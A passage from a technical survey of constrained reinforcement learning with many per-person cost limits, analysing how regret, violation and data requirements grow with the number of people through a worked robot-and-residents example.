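2. Estimate the candidate's margin pessimistically. If this is at least half of the optimistic estimate, the search is over.
3. Otherwise, mix the candidate with the known safe policy so that everyone's expected cost stays within their limit, and run the mixture until the candidate has had a turn.
4. Update the estimates and return to step 1.

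The search takes a number of days proportional to 1/(ζ₀ζ) and ends with a policy whose margin is at least ζ/2. If the original policy already has a margin that large, the algorithm keeps it. The robot then uses this policy as its safe policy while it learns to earn reward. If we leave out S, A, H and logarithms, the total regret is about √K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ). The bound covers m constraints and depends on m only through logarithms and the two margins.

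Zuo and Stradi prove that both terms are necessary. After K days, the robot can't detect differences in expected cost much smaller than 1/√K. If a high-reward policy might exceed someone's limit by that much, the robot has to use a safer policy with probability about 1/(ζ√K). Over K days, that adds up to about √K/ζ days of lower reward.

The other term comes from the search. Suppose the robot knows that one of two promising policies has a large margin, but not which one. Because the known margin is small, the robot can try them on only about a fraction ζ₀/ζ of days. Each trial gives information proportional to ζ², so the robot gains about ζ₀ζ of information a day and needs about 1/(ζ₀ζ) days to tell the policies apart.

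In the visits example, √K/ζ grows by a factor of only 19 between 100 people and 1,000, while the data bounds grow by a factor of 361. These figures are consistent because average daily regret is about 1/(ζ√K), so reaching a fixed average takes 361 times as many days. The search term also grows by a factor of 361 if the known margin stays the same share of the slack.

These methods require someone to supply a policy that is already safe for every person, along with an upper bound on each person's expected cost. If the constraint is a limit on a robot's battery use, an engineer can often do this by making the robot idle more. When the constraints protect thousands of people with competing needs, finding such a policy may be a large part of the original problem.

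### Learning without any slack

The slack matters in the strict results because the learner has to stay safely within an uncertain limit. The requirement that the slack be positive, called Slater's condition, is not always necessary if the designer accepts some violation during learning. Efroni and colleagues' linear programming methods already kept both regret and positive violation to about √K without it. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* extends this to rewards that change arbitrarily from day to day.

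The algorithm keeps a set of all the policies that might satisfy everyone's limit, given the remaining uncertainty. Each day it moves slightly towards policies in this set with high estimated rewards. With high probability, the best safe policy is always in the set, even if it leaves somebody exactly at their limit, so the algorithm never has to move away from it. As the estimates improve, the algorithm removes unsafe policies from the set. In the paper's simulations, it violated the limits much less than two of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms did, and its regret was about the same as that of their linear programming method.

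This would allow the visiting service to learn even with exactly 2,000 people, when the slack is zero. The violation bound grows only logarithmically with the number of people. For the robot, going from one resident to 10,000 raises the bound over ten billion days by about 13%. However, the bound takes roughly that long to fall below the most violation the robot could cause. The method also doesn't guarantee that the limit is met on any particular day, so a resident can be over it repeatedly before the estimates improve.

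The paper also covers constraints that can change arbitrarily between episodes. In that setting, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than K. Even without slack, the method still keeps signed violation to about √K, but it guarantees only a share r/(1 + r) of the reward available without limits. Here r is a margin that must hold for everyone at every step, which is much harder to achieve than a margin over a whole day. If the robot can use an empty corridor for every trip, the limit of 3 disturbances in ten trips leaves everyone a margin of 0.3 per trip, and the guaranteed share is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Once a resident moves into that corridor, every trip puts somebody over the per-trip allowance, and the guaranteed share falls to zero.

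## One price per person: where polynomial growth comes from

The linear programming methods that work without slack solve a large linear program before every episode. Many practical algorithms avoid this by putting a price, also called a Lagrange multiplier, on each person's cost. Known bounds for these pricing algorithms often grow as √m, m or even m³. The linear programming methods use the same observations and their bounds grow only with log m, so most of this growth can't come from a lack of information about people. It comes from how the pricing algorithms set prices, or from how theorists analyse those algorithms.

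### Setting prices by trial and error

Prices turn a problem with limits into an ordinary decision problem. If λ_i is the price on resident i's cost, the robot earns its usual reward minus λ_i for each time it disturbs that resident, and backward induction can find the best policy. The primal-dual method searches for good prices:

1. Set every price to zero.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward minus priced costs.
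3. Compute each resident's expected cost under that policy. Raise the price for residents who are over their limit and lower it for those who are under, but never below zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Return a policy that picks one of the policies from step 2 at random.

In the simplest version of step 3, each price changes by a fixed step size times the resident's expected cost minus their limit. Suppose one resident lives on the first corridor, where a trip earns 1 instead of ½, and their limit is 3. With a step size of 0.03, the price starts at 0 and rises by 0.21 each round the robot makes ten trips past the resident. After three rounds it is 0.63, and the robot avoids the corridor. Each round without trips lowers the price by 0.09. The price then cycles through ten values between 0.42 and 0.69. Three of them are below ½, so the robot makes ten trips in three of every ten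 rounds, an average of exactly three trips per round.

The price rises by 0.03 for every expected disturbance above the limit and falls by 0.03 for every one below, so it tracks the total excess. Because the price never exceeds 0.69, the total excess never exceeds 0.69/0.03 = 23 disturbances. After 1,000 rounds, the average is at most 3.023 per round. This bounds only the signed excess, in which rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, so the swings described earlier can persist.

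The people in the building experience the swings only in online learning, where each round is a real day. If the designer has a simulator, the rounds are calculations on an estimated model.

### All the prices share one budget

The sum of the optimal prices is bounded, however many people there are. Let V* be the highest expected reward achievable within all the limits, and let λ*_i be the optimal price for person i.

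1. At the optimal prices, no policy can achieve more than V* in total, if we count its reward plus λ*_i times each person's margin. This property, called strong duality, holds because a CMDP is a linear program.
2. Apply it to the policy with the most slack. That policy earns some reward V₀ and gives everyone a margin of at least ζ, so its total is at least V₀ + ζ · Σ λ*_i.
3. This total is at most V*, so Σ λ*_i ≤ (V* − V₀)/ζ. Rewards for a day lie between 0 and H, so the sum of the prices is at most H/ζ.

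In the robot's building, the best policy earns 6.5. The policy with the most slack uses each corridor twice, earns 6 and has a slack of 1, so the prices add up to at most (6.5 − 6)/1 = ½. The sum is exactly ½ because a trip through the first corridor is worth ½ more than a trip through any other.

The sum of the prices measures how fast the best achievable reward would rise if everyone's limit rose together. Raising all the limits from 3 to 3.1 would raise the robot's best reward from 6.5 to 6.55. If 2,000 people live on the first corridor, their prices could be 1/4,000 each, or one resident could have a price of ½ and the rest zero. A resident with a price of zero is still protected, so a price does not measure how much someone matters.

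Buckley and colleagues prove a version of this bound for estimated models. The estimated margin may be only half the real one, so their bound on the sum is about twice as high. But they then use only the weaker fact that each price is below this bound. Their algorithm can therefore set each price anywhere between zero and a cap, so the total can be m times the cap. With a cap of H/ζ = 10, it can charge the robot 20,000 for one trip past 2,000 residents, although no trip earns more than 1.

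### Additive and multiplicative updates

To see what the box costs, we can compare the prices the algorithm used with some fixed list of prices λ. Write the excess of person i in round k as g_i(k), their expected cost minus their limit. The price-learning regret is the amount by which the fixed list would have charged more for these excesses:

R(λ) = Σ_k Σ_i (λ_i − λ_i(k)) · g_i(k).

The policy in each round is the best one for that round's prices, so it does at least as well at those prices as the optimal policy within the limits. Its reward can therefore fall short of V* only to the extent that the prices rewarded it for staying below people's limits. Adding this up over K rounds gives, for every fixed list λ,

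total lost reward + Σ_i λ_i · (total excess of person i) ≤ R(λ).

With a list of zeros, this becomes a bound on lost reward. With a list that sets a price of B for one person and zero for everyone else, it bounds that person's excess. B has to be larger than the sum of the optimal prices, because breaking the limits can earn extra reward, up to H/ζ per unit of excess. Setting B = 2H/ζ is enough. So the designer needs low regret only against the list of zeros and one list for each person, which makes m + 1 lists in total.

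The additive update in a box guarantees far more than this. For one price with cap U, it has a regret of at most U·H·√K. Buckley and colleagues add up this bound over all m prices. With U of order H/ζ, the result is of order

m · (H²/ζ) · √K.

This covers even a list that puts everyone at the cap at once, which the argument above never uses.

A multiplicative update keeps the total within the budget instead. The designer divides B among the m people and one unused share. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each person's share by exp(η · g_i), where η is the step size, and rescales all the shares so that they again add up to B. A standard analysis bounds the regret by B · (log(m + 1)/η + η·K·H²/2). The best step size brings this to the order of

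√(log m) · (H²/ζ) · √K.

The logarithm appears because shares compound. Suppose 10,000 residents start with equal shares and only one needs a high price. After that resident's share doubles 14 times relative to the others, it is more than half the budget. Chen and colleagues use multiplicative updates under a limit on the sum in their offline algorithm.

With 10,000 people, the factor is 10,000 for the box and about 3 for the budget. The average error after K rounds falls as 1/√K, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the factor, which is 100 million for the box and about 9 for the budget. In Buckley and colleagues' theorem for their algorithm, for example, the number of rounds grows as m² under relaxed feasibility. These rounds take computing time but no new samples.

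Even with multiplicative updates, prices can let quiet rounds offset noisy ones, and the designer needs a lower bound on the slack to set the budget. The budget grows if adding people reduces the slack.

### Four algorithms for learning online

Efroni and colleagues analyse two linear programming methods and two price-based methods on the same problem, so their paper is a useful test of where the dependence on m comes from. They write I for the number of constraints. Their ρ is a bound on the prices, equal to the reward gap between the best policy and a policy with slack, divided by that policy's slack. Stradi and colleagues use ρ for the slack itself. Reading Efroni's ρ that way would wrongly suggest that the price-based methods lose less reward when the slack is smaller.

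In the table below, P is the price bound, which can be as high as H/ζ. S′ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to, and D is √(S·S′·H⁴·K). The table leaves out logarithms and terms that don't grow with K.

| Algorithm | Work before or after each episode | Lost reward | Worst person's violation | Can good days offset bad ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Solve a linear program over policies and possible models | D | D | No |
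| OptCMDP-bonus | Solve a smaller linear program for one estimated model | D | D | No |
| OptDual-CMDP | Solve a priced problem without limits, then adjust prices | D + P·H·√(m·K) | (1 + 1/P)·√m·D | Yes |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluate the current policy, then adjust it and the prices slightly | D + P·m·H²·√K | (1 + 1/P)·√m·D + m·H²·√K | Yes |

The paper's bounds contain no factor for the number of actions in D. This is probably a mistake, since a learner that starts without data has to try the actions, but it doesn't affect the comparison of how the bounds grow with m.

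For the linear programming methods, m appears only in a logarithm. The linear program requires every resident's optimistic cost estimate to meet the limit. A resident's real cost can exceed the limit only by the error in that resident's estimate, so the proof does not sum errors across residents. The logarithm arises because costs in this model are noisy and initially unknown. Over a million days with δ = 0.05, going from one resident to 10,000 widens the robot's confidence intervals for costs by about 15% and leaves those for transition probabilities unchanged.

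The smaller linear program has a drawback that the table doesn't show. It replaces the search over possible models with exploration bonuses, which can push estimated costs far below zero, so the bound includes an extra constant term. For the robot, this term is up to about 4 billion, compared with about 140,000 for OptCMDP, before constants and logarithms.

With prices, the picture changes. Going from one resident to 10,000 multiplies OptDual-CMDP's violation bound by 100, so the guaranteed average takes 10,000 times as many days to reach a given level. For OptPrimalDual-CMDP, the number of days needed for a given bound on average lost reward grows by a factor of millions. These factors of m enter the proofs at three places:

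- **Estimation errors.** The proof multiplies the Euclidean length of everyone's errors by the Euclidean length of the comparison list of prices. The errors can have a length of √m·D. But to bound one person's violation, the comparison list contains only that person's price, so only that person's error matters. Using this directly removes the √m in front of D.
- **Price updates.** Each excess can be as large as H, so the list of m excesses can have a length of √m·H. The analysis of additive updates depends on this length. It gives √m here instead of the m in the box bound above, because the comparison list contains at most one positive price. A multiplicative update replaces √m with √(log m).
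- **Policy updates.** OptPrimalDual-CMDP doesn't find the best policy for each list of prices. It only shifts probability towards actions that look better, and the error from this grows with the range of the priced costs. If all m prices can be at the cap, the range is H·(1 + m·P), which is about a million for the robot with 10,000 residents and P = 10. If the prices have to share a budget of 2P, the range is H·(1 + 2P), or 210.

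With these three changes, the same argument gives bounds on signed violation that depend on m only through logarithms. So the polynomial growth comes from treating each person's price as if it could be high independently of everyone else's, rather than from the use of prices itself.

Stradi and colleagues' bounds on positive regret and violation contain m for the same reason. Penalizing the learner only for the person with the largest estimated excess would keep the range of penalties independent of m, which suggests that this factor might also be avoidable. Someone would still have to work through the proof for that rule.

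### How a data requirement reaches m³

Buckley and colleagues study a designer with a simulator in the discounted model. They prove that the following numbers of samples are enough, up to logarithms:

- **Relaxed feasibility:** m · SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
- **Strict feasibility:** m³ · SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

With one constraint, both match the bounds that Vaswani and colleagues proved. The powers of m come from two separate steps.

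Like Vaswani and colleagues' method, the algorithm rounds each price to a finite grid. Both bounds include a factor of m because the proof covers every list of rounded prices the algorithm could use.

If each price can take G values, there are G^m possible lists of m prices. The proof applies the union bound over all these lists, so the number of samples grows with the logarithm of their number, m · log G. The grid also has to become finer as m grows, because rounding errors add up over people. For the robot with ε = 0.1 and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, if there is one resident, the price can take about 1.5 billion values, and the logarithm is about 21. With 10,000 residents, each price can take about 15 trillion values, and the logarithm is about 300,000.

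Wu and colleagues' grid of future values, described earlier, would avoid this growth, but it leads to a factor of S instead of m.

The other factor of m² appears only under strict feasibility. In the detailed proof by Buckley and colleagues, it comes from the safety margin, although they attribute it to the same union bound and say that the bound's logarithm is later squared. That logarithm enters the proof only once.

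To satisfy the real limits, the algorithm plans with limits that are stricter by Δ. The proof bounds the resulting loss of reward by 2Δ times the number of people times a bound on each person's price. This allows for the possibility that all m people have the highest price at once. To keep the loss small, the proof has to set

Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ / (40m).

With 10,000 people, the margin Δ is 10,000 times smaller than with one person. The estimates must be accurate to within about Δ, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ². It therefore grows as m², where m is the number of people.

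The paper's earlier bound on the sum of prices removes this factor. The loss from tightening everyone's limit is at most 2Δ times the sum of the prices, and that sum does not grow with m. The margin can then be about ε(1 − γ)ζ/40 for any number of people. This agrees with the earlier argument about mixing in the policy with the most slack.

With that one change, the bound for strict feasibility becomes

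m · SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

For 10,000 people, this is 100 million times lower than the published bound. It would also be a factor of 1/(1 − γ) lower than the best earlier bound in Buckley and colleagues' comparison, which also grows as m. The m³ is therefore not evidence that strict protection for many people needs that much data.

### When a factor of m is better than a factor of S

The remaining factor of m may still be preferable to the extra factor of S in the relaxed bound that grows as S²A·log m.

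The two bounds cross at about 45 people for the robot's 20 states. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, they cross at about 3,700 people. For 10,000 people, Buckley and colleagues' bound is lower once there are more than about 2,500 states, and with a million states it is lower by a factor of about 400. Their bound also holds for any ε up to 1/(1 − γ), while the other holds only for small ε, and the largest ε it allows shrinks as the number of states grows.

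A designer with both proofs can use whichever gives the smaller bound, so the extra factor is at most roughly the smaller of m and S·log m. If the building has 20 states, the factor's growth slows soon after the first few dozen residents.

### Which powers are necessary?

For online learning, Efroni and colleagues' linear programming bounds show that polynomial growth in m is unnecessary, even when quiet days cannot offset noisy ones. Their bounds contain the factor S′, which can be as large as S and does not appear in the best bound for a single limit.

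For offline data, Chen and colleagues' lower bound grows with m, up to a ceiling. This growth comes from the number of actions a constrained policy may have to use, not from prices, and the argument does not apply to a learner with a simulator.

For such a learner, there is a gap between the lower bounds of order SA and the upper bounds above. An upper bound of order SA·log m would close most of it. For the robot with 10,000 residents, this would remove an extra factor of about 20 that comes from the number of states, a modest reduction compared with removing m or m³. It would matter much more for a system with a million states.

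Efroni and colleagues' logarithmic bounds assume that the robot sees the cost to every resident after every trip.

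## When harm is seen one person at a time

The designer can measure every resident's disturbance from a single log of the robot's routes, but only the residents themselves can observe harms such as lost sleep or anxiety. To learn about these harms, the designer may be able to question only one resident a day, may hear from residents only when something has harmed them, or may see only a total for the whole building. The data needed to estimate people's costs can then grow in proportion to m, although the transition probabilities are no harder to learn. No algorithm can avoid that growth unless the costs are related to one another.

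### One answer a day

Suppose the robot follows one fixed policy, and each night it either wakes a given resident (a cost of 1) or doesn't (a cost of 0). The designer wants to know the average costs of all 10,000 residents to within 0.05, with a total failure probability of 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the number of observations needed for each resident is

n = log(2m/δ) / (2ε²) = log(400,000) / 0.005 ≈ 2,580.

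For a single resident, 738 nights of data would be enough. If sensors record everyone every night, 2,580 nights are enough, or about seven years. If the designer instead interviews one resident a day about the previous night, collecting the data takes 25.8 million days, or about 71,000 years. If residents can reliably recall the past 30 nights, the designer still needs 860,000 interviews.

Online learning slows down in the same way. After K days with one interview each, the designer has about K/m answers per resident, so the error in each estimated cost is √m times as large as with full observation. In the linear programming methods described earlier, the part of the violation bound that comes from unknown costs therefore grows by a factor of √m. The daily average of that part takes m times as many days to fall to a given level. This slowdown comes from missing data, whereas the similar factors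 in the price-based methods came from how those methods set prices.

### Reports and totals

One advantage of reports is that any number of residents can send one on the same day. If residents report every harm, reports are as good as full observation, because anyone who sends no report was not harmed. If they report only some harms, a resident who sends no report may still have been harmed. A resident who wakes four times a month and reports a quarter of the incidents sends one report, the same number as a resident who wakes once and always reports it.

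| What the designer learns each day | Days needed to know all 10,000 averages to within 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Everyone's cost | 2,580 |
| One resident's cost | 25.8 million |
| Reports of every harm | 2,580 |
| Reports of a random tenth of harms | 258,000 |
| Only the building's total | No number is enough |

The fourth row assumes that the designer knows the reporting rate. An error of 0.005 in the rate of reports becomes an error of 0.05 in the rate of harm, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 100 times as many days. If reporting rates are unknown and differ between people, more days of data don't solve the problem.

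Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use reports to look for subgroups that suffer more harm than others in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They give conditions on reporting behaviour under which differences in reports reveal differences in true rates of harm. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, their method found subgroups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries. This is useful evidence about groups, but it doesn't establish whether a particular person's harm is over their limit.

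The designer learns even less about individuals from a total. If 500 of the 10,000 residents wake on an average night, each resident might wake one night in twenty, or the same 500 might wake every night. Even if the variation from night to night suggested the second pattern, the designer wouldn't know who the 500 were.

Smaller groups can still be useful if almost everyone is well within their limit. Suppose each resident's limit is 0.05 and their real average is 0.0005. The designer divides the building into 200 groups of 50 and asks each group whether the robot woke anyone. The probability of a "yes" is at most 0.025, and no member's probability can be higher than the group's. Showing that all 200 groups are below 0.05 takes about 1.3 million group answers, compared with 25 million individual ones. If a group fails the test, the designer has to question its members separately.

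### Harms that almost never happen

An accuracy of 0.05 is too coarse for a harm that a given person has a 0.001 probability of suffering each day. That person has a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without it. If the designer interviews one of 10,000 residents each day and asks only about that day, they will learn of harm to a particular resident about once in 10 million days.

Even with complete records, it may take years to identify a resident at higher risk. Suppose everyone's daily probability of harm is 0.001. After 1,000 days, about 37 of the 10,000 residents will have suffered the harm at least five times by chance. A resident whose real probability is five times as high would suffer it five times on average, so their record wouldn't stand out. After 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, the designer could flag anyone with at least 19 incidents. This rule would catch the resident at higher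 risk about 91% of the time and would probably flag nobody else.

Certifying safety takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that all 10,000 probabilities are below 0.001, the designer would need about 12,200 days without an incident. Anyone whose true probability is only slightly below 0.001 would almost certainly have an incident in that time.

The average risk across the building is much easier to learn than any one resident's risk. With 10,000 residents at an average daily risk of 0.001, about ten incidents occur every day, so 100 days of complete records are enough to estimate the average to within a few percent. Protecting each person from rare harms therefore depends heavily on knowing why risk differs between people.

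### Seeing only the chosen action

Bandit theory often deals with a different kind of missing information, in which the learner sees the results of the action it chose but not of the alternatives. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study a bandit with m constraints. When the average costs stay fixed over time, the main term in their bound on positive violation is

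30 · √(AT · log(TAm/δ))

after T rounds with A actions. With five actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to 10,000 raises this term by only 22%. They mention an earlier method whose bounds grow with the square of the number of constraints, which is another case of polynomial growth that comes from the method. But their learner sees all m costs of the action it chose. Hidden alternatives add a factor of about √A, and the number of people still enters only through a logarithm.

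Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, ask whether any action satisfies all the constraints. Most constrained learning methods simply assume that one does. Each action is a list of d numbers, and each constraint's score is an unknown weighted sum of them plus noise. A score of at least zero satisfies the constraint. The test works as follows:

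1. Use the data so far to find the action that could have the best worst score, giving it the benefit of the doubt.
2. Note which constraint this action seems to meet least well.
3. Take the action, observe all the scores, and add the score of the noted constraint to a running total.
4. Stop when the total is too far from zero for chance to explain. A positive total means that some action satisfies every constraint, and a negative total means that none does.

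The expected number of rounds is at most about d²/Γ² + d·log(m/δ)/Γ², ignoring other logarithms. Here Γ is the slack, or the smallest unavoidable violation if the constraints conflict. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the worst case requires at least on the order of d/Γ² rounds.

If we treat each of the robot's trips as a separate choice among five corridors, d is 5 and the slack is 0.1 per trip. Leaving out constants, the bound is about 4,000 trips for one resident and 8,600 for 10,000. This is a quick way to find out whether the limits conflict before looking for the best policy. It also relies on full observation because, although the running total uses only one score per round, the designer needs everyone's scores to decide which one to add.

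### Whom to ask first

In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) study how to find the most effective action that satisfies every constraint when each test checks only one constraint for one action. Their example is a drug whose potency, solubility and toxicity require separate experiments.

A designer can reject a policy after finding one violated constraint. The difficulty of finding one is 1/gap², where the gap is the amount by which the worst constraint exceeds its limit. If a policy puts one resident 0.3 over the limit, for example, the difficulty is 1/0.3², or about 11. To approve a policy, the designer has to check every constraint, so the difficulty is the sum of 1/gap² over all of them, where each gap is now the distance below the limit. For a policy that keeps 10,000 residents 0.05 below their limits, that sum is 10,000/0.05²,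 or 4 million.

Cai and Kandasamy prove that the sum is necessary. With δ = 0.05 and Gaussian noise of variance ¼ (the highest variance a cost between 0 and 1 can have), any reliable method needs at least about 4.2 million tests on average to approve the second policy. The number of tests must therefore grow in proportion to the number of people when their costs are unrelated and each test concerns one person. They also say that their algorithm's sample count doesn't grow linearly with the number of constraints, but this can apply only to the options it rejects.

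Their algorithm tests the constraint that seems most likely to exceed its limit, with a bonus for constraints it has tested less often. It stops testing a constraint once the data show that it is satisfied. This saves many tests when most people are far below their limits. Suppose 9,900 residents are 0.4 below their limits and 100 are 0.05 below. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 39 answers from each resident in the large group and 2,440 from each in the small one, or about 630,000 in total. Questioning everyone 2,440 times would take 24 million answers. The gaps aren't known in advance, so the algorithm needs somewhat more than 630,000.

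Asking the people nearest their limits first helps expose a bad policy quickly. Confirming a good policy takes fewer questions if people further from their limits are asked less, but everyone must still be asked something. Finding the one violated constraint among 10,000 can take far more tests than confirming that it is violated. Cai and Kandasamy do not settle how much of this search is necessary, and their experiments use at most 64 constraints.

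### When people resemble one another

So far, one resident's answers have given no information about another's costs. In a real building, a few features such as corridor, floor and how lightly someone sleeps might explain most of the differences in costs. If the designer knows that residents fall into 20 types, and that residents of the same type have identical costs, the designer has only 20 averages to estimate. That takes about 27,000 answers instead of 25.8 million.

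The designer may not know the features in advance. *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards* (Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for learning them from data. The method applies when a table with a row for each person and a column for each state-action pair has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of a few common patterns. The learner can then estimate the patterns from everybody's data and needs only a few entries from each person to find that person's weights. When the number of patterns is fixed, the total data requirement grows as m + SA instead of m·SA. For the robot with 10,000 residents, that is 10,100 instead of a million, before other factors.

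This result covers sequential decisions in which the learner chooses one person at a time and observes a whole episode with them. However, the learner produces a separate policy for each person, and the result assumes noiseless rewards. If the same trip wakes a resident only half the time, the designer has to repeat the observations. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) drops some of the technical assumptions common in this kind of work, but it also uses noiseless rewards and a separate policy for each task.

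When people are similar but don't follow exact patterns, the designer can start from a pooled average and correct it with each person's own answers. Suppose the real harm to residents has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the average, and each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled average is then as accurate for a typical resident as 100 of that resident's answers. Once the designer has those 100 answers, the best estimate weights them and the pooled average equally, and its typical error is 0.035 instead of 0.05.

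But pooling works worst for the people who most need a personal limit. If one resident's real cost is 0.3 above the average, the equally weighted estimate will be only about 0.15 above it. Pooling data from more neighbours won't correct this. Federated reinforcement learning, in which agents in different environments combine what they learn, has the same trade-off. Zhang, Mitra and Wang (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning speeds up in proportion to the number of agents, but the shared policy falls short of each agent's optimum by an amount proportional to the differences between their environments.

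*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) avoids this bias by assuming that an action's rewards follow the same distribution for every group. The groups differ only in which actions they can take, and they share their observations to reduce the regret of the worst-off group. The assumption does not hold if residents react differently to the same trip.

### When people add to the cost of learning instead of multiplying it

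Even if people are quite different, the designer doesn't have to learn everything again for each one. Multi-distribution learning studies how to find one prediction rule that works well for k populations. The learner can draw a sample from any population it chooses, and the rule's worst loss over all populations must come within ε of the lowest achievable worst loss. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that about

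(d + k)/ε²

samples are enough, up to logarithms, which matches the best known lower bound. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex the available rules are. Learning for one population takes about d/ε² samples.

The algorithm repeatedly finds a good rule for a weighted mixture of the populations, then raises the weights of the populations that the rule serves badly and samples more from them. Finding a rule accounts for the d/ε² term, since the populations share that data, and checking how well each population fares accounts for the k/ε² term.

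With d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and a separate population for each of 10,000 people, this comes to 4.4 million samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying d by the number of populations, instead of adding them, would give 4 billion. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reaches nearly the same bound and concludes that learning for many populations is no harder than learning for one. That holds while the number of populations, k, is no larger than d. In this example k is ten times d, and 10,000 people need 11 times as much data as one.

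The saving depends on using a randomised rule. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to one deterministic rule from the original class can need on the order of dk/ε² samples, which gives the figure of 4 billion. A designer who rules out random decisions may therefore have to collect about 900 times as much data.

The learner also has to choose whom to sample based on earlier results, which would be slow if it had to wait for every answer. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that about √k rounds of sampling are enough to keep the total number of samples near (d + k)/ε², ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 people, the designer could send the questions in about 100 batches.

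As a constrained problem, multi-distribution learning looks for the policy with the most slack when everyone has the same limit. It has no separate reward to maximise within the limits, and the policy makes single predictions instead of sequences of decisions.

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar weighting method for sequential decisions. Its learner is given m reward functions in advance and must find a nearly optimal policy for each. Before each learning episode, it picks one reward at random and follows its current policy for that reward. It then replays these policies to collect fresh data, and raises the probability of picking rewards whose optimistic and cautious estimates are furthest apart.

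This takes about SAH³·log(m)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithms. Chen and Zhang prove a matching lower bound when log m is at most S. For the robot with 10,000 reward functions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 92 million episodes. The formula has no extra term like the one in Ridel and Cohen's bound.

The number of people doesn't add a term here, because the learner knows every reward function and only has to learn the environment. The learner also returns m different policies instead of one that satisfies everyone. The additive bound therefore doesn't yet extend to a constrained robot that has to learn people's cost functions one person at a time. If it did, the k/ε² part would remain, since Cai and Kandasamy's lower bound applies even with only one policy to check.

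## When each person adds to the environment itself

The bounds so far hold the number of states, S, fixed while the number of people grows. This is reasonable if residents differ only in lasting ways, such as which corridor they live on, but not if the robot's best choice depends on who is asleep at the moment. If each resident is either asleep or awake, m residents have 2^m joint conditions. Twenty residents have 1,048,576, which combine with the robot's own 20 states to give the environment about 21 million states. For 10,000 residents, the number of joint conditions has more than 3,000 digits.

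The factor of 2^m grows faster than even the steepest growth described earlier, Buckley and colleagues' factor of m³. It is larger from ten residents onwards, and for 20 residents it is about a million, compared with 8,000 for m³. A bound that grows with S², like HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues', rises by a factor of 4^m, or about a trillion for 20 residents. Ceilings such as min{m, S} no longer help, because S is always larger than m. A better proof can't remove the growth either. Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* that without further structure, the data needed must grow in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

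The designer could leave residents' conditions out of the state and use average costs. This returns the model to 20 states, but the robot can no longer avoid a corridor only while people there are asleep. If the robot's own trips change who is asleep, the averages depend on its policy, so the simplified model may be wrong.

### Describing the state by features

Function approximation replaces the list of states with a shorter description, which in the linear model of Liu, Yang and Vaswani is a set of d known features. The learner needs to sample only about d well-chosen state-action pairs, because it can use the features to combine those results and predict the rest.

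Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, drop the assumption that the features are known. Their learner picks features from a given set that contains the right ones. They prove that regret and signed violation both grow as K^(3/4) over K rounds, again without dependence on S, so halving the average regret or violation per round takes 16 times as many rounds. The bounds leave out much of what happens to people during learning, because they count only one run per round. In each round, the learner also makes 2H extra runs that each end in a randomly chosen action. For the robot, that would be 20 uncounted days for every counted one.

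Both theorems cover a single constraint, although Miryoosefi and Jin's method for many constraints also has a version for linear models. A more basic problem is that d may have to be as large as the number of joint conditions. The transition probabilities form a table with a row for each current state and action and a column for each next state. In a linear or low-rank model, every row is a weighted sum of d basic rows, so d can't be smaller than the table's rank. If residents change independently, the table for any fixed action is the Kronecker product of the residents' own tables, and its rank is the product of their ranks. A resident with two conditions has a table of rank 2 whenever their next condition depends on their present one. Twenty such residents therefore need at least 2^20 features, as many as there are joint conditions, and a bound that grows with d² is then no improvement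 on listing the states.

Features help when a few shared causes determine how everyone's condition changes. Suppose the building has five possible situations, such as a weekday night or a holiday, and each resident's next condition depends only on the situation. Then 100 features, one for each combination of a situation and a robot state, can describe how any number of residents change. Each person's cost must also be linear in these features. The model doesn't fit a resident who sleeps badly for personal reasons.

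### One small process per person

Independence makes linear models large, but it also allows a different solution. In a weakly coupled Markov decision process, each person has a small process with S₁ states and A₁ actions. Given the actions, people's states change independently, and the total reward is the sum of each person's rewards. Only a few shared constraints link the processes, such as a limit on the number of visits a day. *Restless bandits* are the special case with two actions per person, act or don't act, and one shared budget. They are called "restless" because people's states change even when nobody acts.

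The visiting service from earlier fits this description. Suppose each person is either coping or struggling, and a visit raises the chance that they cope the next day. Let y_i(s, a) be the long-run share of days on which person i is in condition s and the service takes action a. The linear program is:

- **Maximise** the average reward, Σ y_i(s, a) · r_i(s, a), summed over people, conditions and actions.
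- **One shared row:** the average number of visits a day is at most the budget B.
- **Flow rows for each person:** the person enters each condition as often as they leave it, and their shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
- **One row for each personal limit:** for example, person i receives a visit on at least a share η_i of days.

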